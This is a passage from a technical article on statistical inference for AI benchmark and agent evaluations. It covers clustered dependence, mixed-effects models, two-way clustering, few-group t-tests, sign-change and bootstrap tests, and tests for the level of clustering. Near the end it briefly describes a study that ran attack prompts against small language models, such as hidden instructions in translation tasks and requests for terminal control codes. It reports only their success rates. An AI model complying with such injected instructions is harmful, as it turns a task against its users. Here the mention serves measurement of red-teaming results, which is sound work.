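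The 95% figure depends on those settings. In another simulation, D'Oro and colleagues reduced the standard deviation between scenarios to 8 points and used ten scenarios per app. Resampling runs alone then gave 60% coverage, while the full method covered the true value every time. Judging by the widths they report, the full method's intervals were roughly twice as wide as necessary, which fits the double counting described above. Coverage of 100% from a nominal 95% method is also a failure, because overly wide intervals can hide real differences between models.

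The 95% coverage also applies only to the 15 apps tested. D'Oro and colleagues treat the apps as a fixed, curated set and never resample them, so their interval doesn't account for other apps being harder or easier. In the simulation, success rates ranged from 16% to 62% between apps. If the standard deviation between apps was about 13 points, which is plausible for that range, a new set of 15 apps would contribute 3.4 points to the standard error, more than the scenarios do. The interval would then contain the average for new apps only about 73% of the time. DigiWorld supports claims about new scenarios and configurations in its own apps, which is enough for ranking agents on the benchmark but not for predicting how they would perform on a user's phone.

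### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model describes the variation at each level instead of leaving it unspecified. For the running example, it is

score = μ + environment effect + scenario effect + run error

The environment and scenario effects are random draws, each with its own variance, and the model's main task is to estimate those variances.

With equal group sizes, the variance between environments can be estimated by subtraction. If the scenario averages within an environment have a variance of 0.0494, and each environment's average covers five scenarios, then the scenarios contribute 0.0494 / 5 = 0.0099 to the variance of that average. The 12 environment averages have a variance of 0.0307, which leaves 0.0208 for the environments themselves, close to the true value of 0.021. Software usually estimates the variances by maximum likelihood, which also handles unequal groups.

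The standard error for new environments is again 5.1 points, so with balanced data the model does not make this one estimate more precise. However, it estimates a separate variance for each level. The analyst can therefore use one fit to calculate intervals for the tested scenarios, new scenarios and new environments, and to work out how much adding runs or environments would narrow them.

Milletarì and Kundu derive a two-level version that requires no particular distribution:

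Var(average) = (τ² + v) / M

Here M is the number of tasks, τ² is the variance of their true success probabilities, and v is the average variance in a task's observed success rate that comes from its limited number of runs. In one simulated data set with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%. The formula gave a standard error of 7.3 points, while treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. Adding runs per task reduces only v. With 100 runs per task, the correct standard error would in theory be about 6.5 points, but treating all runs as independent would give 1.1.

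Milletarì and Kundu apply the same formula with whole business domains as the units. The Thinkingbox benchmark has about 500 tasks but only five domains, so the standard error for a claim about new domains would be imprecise. They assume that tasks are drawn independently and that runs are independent given the task. They leave the case where runs influence one another for future work.

A mixed-effects model makes stronger assumptions than the cluster-robust formula. It usually treats all scenarios in an environment as equally correlated and assumes the variance between scenarios is the same in every environment. If correlation is stronger in some environments or fades over time, the model's standard error may be wrong. The simplest check is to also calculate the cluster-robust standard error, using the top-level groups as clusters. If the two standard errors differ greatly, it means the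 model doesn't account for some of the dependence, or there are too few groups for either to be reliable.

An estimated environment variance of exactly zero is another warning sign. With few environments, their averages can by chance differ no more than the variation between scenarios would produce, and the software then sets the environment variance to zero. As a result, the model treats all 60 scenarios as independent, and its interval for new environments is too narrow.

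Models for scores of 0 and 1 usually work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the success probability to the failure probability. Suppose the log-odds of scenarios are normally distributed with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1.5, which gives about the same spread in success rates as in the running example. A scenario with average log-odds then has a success rate of 77%, but the average success rate over all scenarios is 70%. Converting the model's central estimate straight into a percentage gives 77%. To get 70%, the analyst has to convert each scenario's log-odds into a success rate and then average those rates over the distribution of scenarios. The narrow intervals that NIST got from such a model can justify this extra step.

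### Groups of unequal size

If groups differ in size, the analyst has to choose between weighting runs equally and weighting groups equally. Suppose the weakest environment in the running example, with a success rate of 37%, had 1,000 runs instead of 100. The success rate over all 2,100 runs would be 55.9%, but the average of the 12 environments' success rates would still be 70%.

Weighting runs equally is appropriate if future use will be spread over environments in the same proportions as the runs. Weighting environments equally is appropriate if the claim is about a typical environment, or if the number of runs per environment was chosen only for convenience. The two averages should be close when the number of runs per environment is unrelated to difficulty, so a large gap is a sign that the choice of weighting matters and that the report should state which was used.

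The choice also affects precision. In this example, the cluster-robust standard error is 9.6 points with equal weight for runs and 5.1 with equal weight for environments. Because the large environment dominates the total, the 2,100 runs have an effective number of groups of only 4.0, and a standard error based on so few groups is unreliable.

DigiWorld gives each app equal weight. Its shopping app has 58 scenarios and its music app has 14, so a music scenario counts about four times as much as a shopping scenario. Jo and Wilson's method likewise gives each question equal weight, however many wordings it has. A mixed-effects model instead weights each group by the precision of its average. In the example, the environment with 1,000 runs would get only about 4% more weight than the others, because extra runs of the same scenarios don't reduce the variation between scenarios or environments.

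When resampling groups of unequal size, the analyst should recalculate the number of runs in every draw. A draw that contains the large environment twice has far more runs than one without it, so dividing its successes by the original 2,100 runs would give a meaningless rate, possibly above 100%.

### Crossed tasks and users

If every user attempts every task, grouping the data by user or by task alone does not produce independent groups. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) has this problem because its 53 runners shared cases. Its bootstrap draws runners and then cases within each runner. This allows for dependence within a runner but, as the study notes, does not fully account for cases that several runners share.

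For a claim about new tasks and new users, the usual solution is to calculate three cluster-robust variances and combine them:

variance = (variance grouped by task) + (variance grouped by user) − (variance grouped by task–user combination)

The first two terms both include each score's covariance with itself and with other scores for the same task and user, so the third term removes the duplicate. In this small example, four agent users each attempt four tasks once, and 1 marks a success:

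| Task | User A | User B | User C | User D | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Successes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The average score is 62.5%, or an average of 2.5 successes per task and per user. The squared deviations of the task totals from 2.5 add up to 5, and so do those of the user totals. The squared deviations of the 16 individual scores from 0.625 add up to 3.75. Grouping by both task and user gives a standard error of √(5 + 5 − 3.75) / 16, or 15.6 percentage points. Grouping by task alone or by user alone gives 14.0 points, and treating the scores as independent gives 12.1.

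This method assumes that two scores are independent if they share neither a task nor a user, and it needs many tasks and many users. It can also produce a negative variance. For example, if every task and every user had the same number of successes, the first two terms would be zero and the third would still be subtracted. *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering* proposes an estimator that avoids negative variances by estimating the contributions of tasks, users and their combinations separately and setting negative estimates to zero.

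The same study examines when two-way methods work. Besides differences between tasks and between users, the data may contain interactions, where some tasks suit some users better than others. For example, half the tasks might suit users who write short instructions and the other half might suit users who write long ones, with both kinds of user equally successful overall. If an average is made up mainly of such interactions, its distribution does not become approximately normal as tasks and users are added, so the usual intervals can be wrong even in very large samples.

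In the table, a task or user effect is strong if it adds far more to the variance of the average than chance variation in single scores does, and moderate if it adds a similar amount.

| Task and user effects | Interactions | Usual two-way variance | Hybrid bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one strong | Any | Valid | Valid |
| Moderate | Negligible | Valid | Valid |
| Negligible | Negligible | Valid | Valid |
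| Negligible | Substantial | Not valid | Valid |
| Moderate | Substantial | Not valid | Not valid |

The study's own method, the hybrid bootstrap, estimates the task, user and interaction parts of each score and multiplies them by random signs to create artificial data sets. It adjusts its settings depending on whether the resulting averages look normally distributed. A simpler bootstrap that draws tasks and users separately, with replacement, tends to overstate the chance variation in single scores.

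No method can fill the gap in the last row without specifying the process that generated the data. The study proves that no procedure is reliable there for every process it considers, and that the data can't reliably distinguish this case from the one in the row above. Accepting wider intervals doesn't solve this, because a method that is accurate in the first four cases can't also be guaranteed to be conservative in the fifth.

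According to the study, the only obstacle is that the true variances of the task and user effects are unknown. A version of the bootstrap that uses the true values works in all five cases. Earlier evaluations with many more tasks and users could therefore help, although they would provide only estimates of those variances and the proof requires exact values.

Even the solvable cases can be hard to tell apart in samples of ordinary size. With 20 groups in each dimension, the study's classifier correctly identified moderate effects without interactions in 54% of simulations, and the absence of both effects and interactions in 69%. With 200 groups in each dimension, these figures rose to 96% and 92%. The hybrid bootstrap is designed not to require every classification to be correct.

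Evaluators who can still change the design may be able to avoid the problem by giving each user a separate set of tasks. The tasks are then nested in users, so the analyst can treat each user's observations as one group. However, the analyst can no longer separate differences between users from differences between their tasks, and the evaluation needs enough users to serve as groups.

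## Computing intervals from few independent groups

The cluster-robust standard error of 5.1 points for new environments comes from only 12 success rates, so it is imprecise. The usual 95% interval treats it as exact. This makes little difference with hundreds of groups, but with only a few it can make the interval far too narrow.

### Why the usual interval is too narrow

If group averages are normally distributed, a standard error estimated from 12 groups typically differs from the true one by about 21%, and one estimated from five groups by about 34%. These errors reduce coverage on average, because an interval that is too narrow loses more coverage than one that is too wide by the same amount gains.

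The margins in the last column of the table use a standard deviation of 17.6 points for environment averages, which follows from the variance components of the running example. The correct multiplier comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard error.

| Groups | Coverage with the multiplier 1.96 | Correct multiplier | Correct 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
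| 2 | 70% | 12.71 | 158 |
| 3 | 81% | 4.30 | 43.7 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.78 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 89% | 2.57 | 18.5 |
| 12 | 92% | 2.20 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 94% | 2.09 | 8.2 |

These coverages already include the correction factor √(G / (G − 1)). Without it, coverage with five groups is 85%.

One dominant group can cause the same problem even when there are many others. In the earlier example where the weakest environment has 1,000 runs instead of 100, that environment is 36 points below the average of the others. But it pulls the overall average down to 55.9%, so it is only 19 points below the overall average. The cluster-robust standard error of 9.6 points uses this smaller deviation.

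MacKinnon and colleagues describe a jackknife standard error, which measures how much the result changes when the analyst leaves out each group in turn:

standard error = √( (G − 1)/G × sum over groups of (result without the group − full result)² )

When the groups are the same size, this equals the corrected formula for an average. In the example with one large environment, it gives 16.8 points, because leaving that environment out raises the average by 17 points. MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend checking each group's leverage, which for a plain average is its share of the observations. The large environment has 48% of the observations, compared with 8% if all 12 environments were the same size.

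With few groups, an interval can be unreliable even if it uses a t multiplier instead of 1.96. Differences in group size act like heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution, and the t-test can then perform poorly (Mueller, 2020, *A More Robust t-Test*).

### A t-test on group estimates

Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, propose a simple method for small numbers of groups:

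1. Calculate the result separately in each of the q groups, for example the success rate in each environment.
2. Take the plain average of these q estimates, and their standard deviation s.
3. Use the interval: average ± t × s / √q, where t comes from the t-distribution with q − 1 degrees of freedom.

Twelve environments give 11 degrees of freedom, so the t multiplier is 2.201. With a standard deviation of 0.176, the interval is 70% plus or minus 11.2 points, or 58.8% to 81.2%. (The 12 observed rates have a standard deviation of 0.175, which gives a margin of 11.1 points.) The normal multiplier gave a margin of 9.9 points.

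The method requires the group estimates to be approximately independent, unbiased for the same quantity and roughly normal. It does not require equal variances or any knowledge of the dependence within groups. Ibragimov and Müller can drop the textbook t-test's assumption of equal variances because of a theorem that Bakirov and Székely proved in 2005. For independent normal observations with a common mean, unequal variances never raise the false positive rate of a two-sided t-test above its nominal level, provided that level is 8.3% or lower. A 95% interval therefore has this guarantee with any number of groups, while a 90% interval has it only with 14 or fewer.

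Unequal variances make the test more conservative than necessary. In Ibragimov and Müller's calculations, the false positive rate of a 5% test could fall far below 5% with four groups but stayed near 4% or above with 16. With 16 equal groups, if all observations are in fact independent, not knowing the variance reduces the test's power (the probability of detecting a real effect) by at most 5.8 percentage points. An analyst who doubts that 16 small groups are independent can merge them into eight larger ones, but the interval will usually be wider.

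Two groups are enough for a valid test, although Kojevnikov and Song prove that they are not enough to estimate the variance consistently. Such a test is rarely useful because the interval is usually very wide. For example, success rates of 65% and 75% in two environments give an interval of 70% plus or minus 64 percentage points.

Each group supplies one estimate, so the environment with 1,000 runs would count as much as any other, and the interval would still be 70% plus or minus 11.2 points. That interval is for the average success rate across environments, so the method does not provide one for the 55.9% average over runs.

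Ibragimov and Müller justify the normality assumption by noting that an estimate from a large group averages many observations, but they add that this argument weakens when correlation within groups is very strong. For a claim about new environments, the argument covers only part of the variation. More scenarios and runs make each observed rate approximately normal around that environment's true rate, but the true rates themselves may be far from normal. If the agent nearly always succeeds in ten environments and nearly always fails in two, the rates across environments will not be close to normal, however many runs it does. The 12 rates in the example range from 37% to 90% and lean moderately towards low values, which is probably tolerable.

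### Comparing models or conditions

When two models attempt the same tasks, the analyst can calculate the difference between their success rates in each environment and apply the t-test to those differences. This is often the best use of the method, because the differences tend to be more symmetric than the success rates.

If some environments have a new tool and others do not, the estimates cannot be paired. Ibragimov and Müller, in *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters*, show how to use a two-sample t-statistic instead, again with one estimate per group. If evaluators try the tool in only one environment, the problem is harder because a single estimate contains no information about its own variability. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) handles this by assuming a limit on how variable the treated group is relative to the others. For example,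 the analyst might assume that its standard deviation is at most twice the largest among the untreated groups. The analyst cannot confirm that limit from the scores, so they need to justify it with information from outside the data.

### Sign-change tests

A sign-change test assumes symmetry instead of normality. Suppose one model leads another by 8, 5, 11, 2 and 6 points in five environments, an average of 6.4. If neither model is better and each difference is equally likely to favour either one, all 32 combinations of plus and minus signs are equally likely. Only two combinations, all plus and all minus, give an average at least 6.4 points from zero. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 6.25%.

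No other result from five environments could give a smaller p-value. With q groups, the minimum is

smallest two-sided p-value = 2 / 2^q

With five groups, the test can never reach the 5% level, however large and consistent the differences are. With six, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%, and the test reaches the 5% level only if all six differences have the same sign. With 12 groups, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05%.

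The t-test gives a p-value of 1.3% for the same five differences. The extra evidence comes entirely from assuming normality, which lets the test use how similar the differences are as well as their signs. Five groups provide very little data for checking that assumption.

To get a confidence interval, the analyst tests every possible value of the average and keeps those that the test does not reject. To test a success rate of 60%, for instance, the analyst subtracts 60 percentage points from each environment's rate and flips the signs of the differences. In the running example, using all 4,096 sign combinations gives a 95% interval from 58.5% to 81.2%, almost the same as the t-test's. With five environments, the test would reject no value, so the interval would run from 0% to 100%.

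Symmetry is easier to justify for differences between models than for success rates. If two models behave alike in every environment, swapping their names changes only the sign of each difference, so the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero. Success rates for a capable agent often bunch near 100%, with a few much lower, so they may not be symmetric around their mean.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

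The wild cluster bootstrap extends sign changes to regressions and other analyses where each group doesn't have its own estimate. To test a hypothesised value:

1. Fit the model with that value imposed, and calculate the residual of every observation.
2. For each group, pick +1 or −1 at random and multiply all of the group's residuals by it.
3. Add the new residuals to the fitted values to create an artificial data set.
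4. Calculate the t-statistic from this data set, using the cluster-robust standard error.
5. Repeat many times, and find how often the artificial t-statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

Using one sign for a whole group preserves the dependence within it. For a plain average over equal groups, the procedure reduces to the sign-change test, so it has the same minimum p-value. Drawing 10,000 artificial data sets doesn't lower that minimum when there are only five groups, because five groups allow only 32 different sign patterns.

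Some analysts avoid this limit by using multipliers with six possible values, which gives 7,776 patterns for five groups. This makes the p-values less coarse, but the data still come from five groups, and the exact guarantee based on symmetry no longer applies. If one group dominates or only one group is treated, the result may depend mostly on that group's sign, and the wild bootstrap can also be unreliable.

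### Bayesian intervals for small evaluations

Small evaluations have similar problems even when the questions are independent. *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) studies intervals based on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations are approximately normal. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, its estimated standard error is zero and the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. The paper shows real cases of this on a 20-question test of tool use, along with intervals that extend above 100%.

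The Wilson interval avoids both faults by calculating the standard error at each hypothesised success rate instead of the observed one. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible gives nearly the same range. In simulations with 3 to 100 independent questions, these two methods had close to the intended coverage, while the normal and bootstrap intervals fell well short of it in the smaller samples.

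Bowyer and colleagues also simulated groups of five related questions, with 2, 6, 20 or 60 groups. Cluster-robust normal intervals and a grouped bootstrap both had too little coverage when there were few groups. Of all the methods tested, only a Bayesian model that includes the groups had the right coverage at every size. It assumes that each group's success rate comes from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration d, so that two answers in a group have correlation 1 / (d + 1). The calculation is short:

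1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their prior distributions, which represent what is plausible before seeing the data.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of successes in every group.
3. Resample the values of θ according to these weights, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The comparison favours this method because the simulated data came from the same distributions that it uses as its prior. A correctly calculated Bayesian interval necessarily has the right average coverage on such data. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried other distributions for the success rate. Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal methods, although the mismatch with the prior made some intervals too wide.

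The prior for d needs particular attention when there are few groups. The default prior implies an average correlation of about 0.6, with a probability of about one in 8,000 that the correlation is below 0.1. In the running example, two runs in the same environment have an average correlation of about 0.14, and the default prior gives a value that low a 0.2% chance. With 12 environments, the prior would pull the estimated correlation upwards and make the interval too wide. An analyst can change the prior in one line of the published code, and should do so if earlier evaluations suggest weaker dependence.

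The grouped simulations also used the normal multiplier instead of the t-distribution, so part of the failure they show is easy to fix. Bowyer and colleagues tried t-intervals for comparing two models on independent questions. Coverage improved, but with three questions the intervals were wider than the whole range from 0 to 1, and they concluded that such intervals are not useful. But a very wide interval accurately reflects how little three observations can show. The Bayesian interval is narrower because the prior adds information that is not in the data.

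### What evalstats adds

In September 2026, Arawjo released evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations (*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*). The choices are based on simulations with 12 success rates from 2% to 98%, 14 distributions of continuous scores between 0 and 1, and 13 distributions of ratings from 1 to 5. Some distributions were deliberately difficult, such as one in which 70% of scores are exactly zero. Arawjo simulated 2,000 data sets for single averages and 300 for comparisons for each combination of distribution and sample size, and separately drew small samples from real benchmark results.

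The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. The last column is the lowest coverage for any one combination.

| Scores | Method | 15 items | 100 items | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Normal interval | 69.1% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Success or failure | Bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Success or failure | Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Continuous | t-interval | 87.9% | 94.0% | 37.6% |
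| Continuous | t-interval on log-odds scale | 95.4% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| Ratings | t-interval | 94.5% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Continuous, paired differences | t-interval | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86.7% |

These simulations treat items as independent, but they are also relevant to groups, because success rates from 15 environments are 15 continuous scores between 0 and 1. The fourth row is therefore a demanding test of Ibragimov and Müller's normality condition. The t-interval performed badly for some distributions, and more runs per environment would not have helped. For paired differences, it was accurate on average with only 15 items.

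Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back helps with skewed rates and keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. For the 12 environments, this gives roughly 58% to 80%, close to the ordinary t-interval. A large gap between the two intervals would suggest that the result depends on the assumed distribution.

Arawjo found that for paired successes and failures, the lowest coverage was 91.7% for an interval by Bonett and Price and 89.0% for Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 items, probably because it uses a fixed number of draws from the prior, few of which fit a large data set well. evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for 12 environment averages. It would report statistics if an analyst entered the 1,200 runs as separate items, but it would treat the runs as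 independent.

### How uncertain an estimated correlation is

Instead of using a t-test, an analyst could estimate the intraclass correlation and put it into Kish's formula, but with few groups the estimate is often too imprecise. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) provides an example using MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For each pair of neighbouring models in a top-ten ranking, Kotawala estimated how strongly the difference between their scores was correlated within subjects.

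Each range in the table covers the middle 90% of the results from resampling the 14 subjects. The ranges for the design effect follow from Kotawala's published sample-size requirements.

| Ranks compared | Lead, in points | Intraclass correlation | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.0004 (−0.0003 to 0.0012) | 1.4 (1.0 to 1.9) |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.036 (0.021 to 0.044) | 31.5 (17 to 41) |
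| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.0067 (0.0026 to 0.0104) | 6.7 (3.2 to 9.8) |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.012 (0.004 to 0.020) | 11.5 (4.1 to 17.7) |

Subjects have 859 questions on average, so even small errors in these small correlations matter. For the models ranked fifth and sixth, the 12,032 questions could be equivalent to between about 1,200 and 3,700 independent ones. The correlation also differs greatly between pairs of models on the same benchmark, so an estimate for one comparison is a poor substitute for another.

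The true uncertainty is probably even larger, because resampling so few groups understates it. If differences between subjects are normally distributed, standard theory for 13 degrees of freedom gives a 90% range of about 18 to 69 for the design effect of 31.5, compared with 17 to 41 from resampling.

Kotawala calls a lead unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a lead of that size 80% of the time. Of the nine leads between neighbouring models, four were unresolved when questions were treated as independent and six when they were grouped by subject. Leaving out one subject at a time left five or six unresolved. Splitting every subject in two left five unresolved, and grouping questions into four levels of difficulty left all nine unresolved. Grouping by difficulty is hard to justify as a sampling design, since Kotawala defined difficulty by the same ten models' scores.

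The t-distribution allows for the uncertainty in an estimated design effect, which is lost when the estimate is treated as exact. If the claim covers new subjects, Kotawala's figures imply that fourth place leads fifth by about 6.6 ± 5.4 points and fifth leads sixth by 1.9 ± 2.6. Both margins would be about 0.9 if the questions were independent. The first lead is still statistically significant. Kotawala counts it as unresolved because detecting such a lead 80% of the time is a stricter requirement. The second lead is no longer significant, although the ordinary test for independent questions gave a p-value below 0.0001.

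## Testing the grouping and estimating it from other data

The methods so far take the groups as given, but an analyst may doubt them. Scenarios in the same environment could be independent, or prompts from different sources could be related. The scores provide some evidence on this, and so can other data, such as the wording of the prompts or earlier models' results on the same tasks.

### Testing fine groups against coarse ones

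In the running example, the standard error for new environments was 3.4 points when grouping by scenario and 5.1 when grouping by environment. *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) provides a test of whether such a gap could be due to chance. The null hypothesis is that the fine groups (here scenarios) are large enough, and the alternative is that the analyst needs the coarse ones (environments).

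For an average, the test uses the total deviations from the cluster-robust formula. The analyst squares the total for each environment, squares the total for each scenario, and subtracts the second sum from the first:

θ = (sum of squared environment totals) − (sum of squared scenario totals)

What remains is the products of totals for different scenarios in the same environment. If scenarios are independent, positive and negative products tend to cancel and θ is close to zero. Here is a small example with four environments, each with two scenarios of ten runs:

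| Environment | Scenario totals | Sum of their squares | Square of environment total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +2 | 13 | 25 |
| B | +1, +2 | 5 | 9 |
| C | −1, −2 | 5 | 9 |
| D | −3, −2 | 13 | 25 |

The columns add up to 36 and 68, so θ is 32. Its standard error under the null hypothesis is

√( 2 × sum over environments of [ (sum of squares)² − sum of fourth powers ] )

which is √320, or 17.9. The test statistic is 32 / 17.9 = 1.79. With many groups the statistic is approximately normal, and 1.79 would give a one-sided p-value of 3.7%. Four environments are too few for that approximation, so MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, with one random sign per scenario. After each of 999 random draws of the signs, the analyst subtracts the new average and recalculates the statistic. The p-value is the share of these artificial statistics that exceed the real one. The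 random signs remove any dependence between scenarios, so the artificial statistics show how large the real one could be by chance.

The bootstrap can change the test's conclusion. MacKinnon and colleagues applied the test to a Tennessee experiment on class sizes, with 3,989 pupils in 330 classrooms and 75 schools. When they estimated the effect of a teacher's aide, the test of classrooms against schools had a p-value of 3.1% by the normal approximation and 34.4% by the bootstrap. Their regression removed differences between schools, and doing so creates artificial correlations when a school has only three or four classrooms. In simulations with the same regressors, the normal approximation falsely rejected up to about 70% of the time, and the bootstrap 7% to 9% for classrooms against schools. An evaluation that removes differences between environments with only a few scenarios each could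 have the same problem.

The same data can also need different groupings for different quantities. For the effect of small classes, the bootstrap p-value was 0.4%, which favours grouping by school, but the result for teacher's aides favours grouping by classroom. A model's success rate may need grouping by environment even if its lead over another model does not, because much of the difficulty that scenarios share cancels out when one success rate is subtracted from the other.

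### Testing several levels in sequence

When runs are nested in scenarios and scenarios in environments, the analyst first tests the null hypothesis that runs are independent against the alternative that they are grouped by scenario. If the test does not reject, the analyst treats the runs as independent. If it rejects, the analyst tests grouping by scenario against grouping by environment, and uses environments if that test also rejects and scenarios if it does not.

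False positives do not accumulate, because the procedure chooses coarse groups only after two rejections. In simulations with 8 coarse groups, 48 fine groups and no dependence, the procedure with tests at the 5% level chose no grouping 95% of the time, fine groups 4.75% of the time and coarse groups 0.25% of the time. As the sample grows, the chance of choosing groups that are too small approaches zero.

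The sequence can stop too early, so in samples of ordinary size it detects coarse dependence less often than a direct test of independent runs against grouping by environment. But the direct test often missed dependence within fine groups. An analyst with a strong reason to suspect dependence within environments can use the direct test.

In the simulations with 10 coarse groups, increasing the number of fine groups from 20 to 40 greatly improved the test's power, while going from 40 to 100 added much less. Unequal group sizes reduced power, but the bootstrap's false positive rate stayed close to 5%.

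### A randomization test for few groups

The theory behind that test assumes many coarse groups. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (Cai, 2022) offers an alternative for data with few coarse groups and few fine groups. This test uses only the sign of each scenario's deviation, so a few scenarios with very large deviations cannot dominate the result.

Suppose three environments have four scenarios each, and the analyst knows the true average. In each environment, all four scenarios fall on the same side of that average. If the scenarios were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, this would happen with probability (1/8)³, or 0.2%.

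The true average is unknown, and an error in estimating it shifts every deviation in the same direction, which can look like correlation. Cai's test therefore tries every possible value of the average and keeps the largest p-value. This controls false positives but makes the test conservative. A candidate average in the middle of one environment's success rates splits that environment's signs, which weakens the evidence even if the environments differ. The test also needs many runs per scenario and cannot detect negative correlation, although ignoring negative correlation only makes intervals too wide.

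### Why a non-significant result does not establish independence

A test can fail to reject because there is no dependence or because there is too little data to detect it. In the running example, the variance between environments is 0.021. If scenario averages are roughly normal, a standard one-sided F-test at the 5% level would detect it about 79% of the time. In the other 21% of campaigns, analysts who switched to scenario groups would get intervals that contain the true success rate only about three-quarters of the time.

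Weaker dependence is harder to detect but can still matter. If the variance between environments were 0.007, the F-test would detect it only about a third of the time. When the test missed it, the scenario-based interval would have about 88% coverage. None of these tests would detect a shock that moves all environments equally, because it cancels out of the deviations.

Choosing the groups by a test also changes what the final interval means. Its nominal coverage assumes that the analyst would have used the same groups whatever the data showed. An analyst who tests first tends to choose the narrower interval when the environments happen to look alike in the sample.

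MacKinnon and colleagues measured this effect in simulations with 12 coarse groups, the same number as in the running example. With no coarse dependence, intervals chosen by a pre-test had slightly too much coverage. With moderate dependence, they had less coverage than intervals that always used coarse groups, and a pre-test at the 5% level was clearly worse than one at 20%. With strong dependence, the test nearly always rejected, so the difference disappeared. Always using fine groups was far worse, with coverage below 90% even when coarse dependence was modest.

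They consider the 20% pre-test a reasonable compromise, and also suggest reporting intervals for every plausible level. But if the claim concerns new environments and the evaluators chose environments first, the environment is the sampling unit whatever the test or the intervals show. The test is more useful for questions that the design leaves open, such as whether tasks from the same template are related. A rejection is a good reason to use larger groups, but a non-significant result is a poor reason to use smaller ones.

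### Groups learned from a measure of distance

Some data have no natural groups, only a measure of how far apart observations are. For example, an analyst may expect runs on the same server to be more alike if they took place closer together in time. *Inference for Dependent Data with Learned Clusters* (Cao, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) forms groups from such a measure with k-medoids. This algorithm picks k observations as centres, assigns every other observation to the nearest centre, and swaps centres with other observations as long as this reduces the sum of squared distances.

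To choose the number of groups, k, the method fits a simple model in which correlation fades with distance, and simulates data from it. For each k up to a small maximum, such as 8, it calculates the false positive rate and the power at several p-value thresholds. It keeps the combination of k and threshold with the highest power among those with a simulated false positive rate of at most 5%. The final test is either Ibragimov and Müller's t-test on group estimates or a sign-change test.

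The groups don't have to match a "true" grouping, which usually doesn't exist. Observations on either side of a boundary are still related, but if the groups are large and compact, few observations are close to a boundary, so the group averages are nearly independent. The proof requires dependence to fade with distance and observations to be spread fairly evenly. It does not cover ordinary cluster-robust standard errors, which require the groups to be more alike.

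Cao and colleagues re-analysed a study of insurgent attacks and voter turnout in 205 Afghan districts over two election rounds. The original study treated districts as independent and found a significant effect, but neighbouring districts were correlated. With learned groups, every 95% interval included zero. In their simulations, the t-test and the sign-change test controlled false positives even when the fitted model of correlation was wrong. Treating districts as independent and using a stricter threshold did so only when the model was right.

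The distance measure is an assumption that the analyst has to defend. For example, grouping runs by time will not help if the main shared influence is a document that the evaluators used in both the first and the last hour.

### Does similar wording mean related errors?

A common way to measure the distance between prompts is to use text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* used embeddings to calculate the Hopkins statistic for 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. The statistic is about 0.5 for points scattered uniformly at random and close to 1 for tightly clustered points, and the paper found values from 0.61 to 0.90. These values show that the prompts cluster by wording, as expected of real text, but not that a model's errors cluster in the same way.

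The paper's evidence about errors comes from four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts. Two small language models answered every prompt 25 times. The statistical model sorts prompts into groups by their embeddings and gives every prompt in a group the same success probability. The number of groups is unknown, so the statistical model gives more weight to group counts that fit the observed scores well.

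These groups helped to predict the results of prompts left out of the fit, which they would not do if wording were irrelevant, but the improvement varied widely. For one of the language models, grouping reduced the average prediction error by 73% on prompts that ask for terminal control codes, but by only 4% on prompts that hide an instruction in a translation task. The comparison also favoured grouping, because the prompts left out were usually very similar to some of those used for fitting.

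Similar wording is a reason to suspect related errors, but not proof of them. Two arithmetic questions may differ only in their numbers, yet one may be much harder. Two tasks with completely different wording may both fail because they depend on the same broken tool, and prompt embeddings would not show that link. Records of where the prompts came from are better evidence when they exist. An analyst can also use the method of MacKinnon and colleagues to test single prompts against embedding groups.

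The paper estimates that treating prompts as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Yet with its main type of embedding, the corrected interval was narrower than the ordinary one in all eight combinations of model and attack. For the control-code prompts, one model's interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%. The corrected interval is narrower because it accounts for uncertainty about the success rates of the groups in the data, but not for the possibility that new groups would have different rates. It therefore suits a claim about the groups tested. For a claim about new kinds of prompt, the analyst could run a t-test on the averages of the embedding groups.

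The correction also changed the estimate itself, from 31% to 26% in that example, because each group counts equally however many prompts it contains.

### Finding related observations from other outcomes

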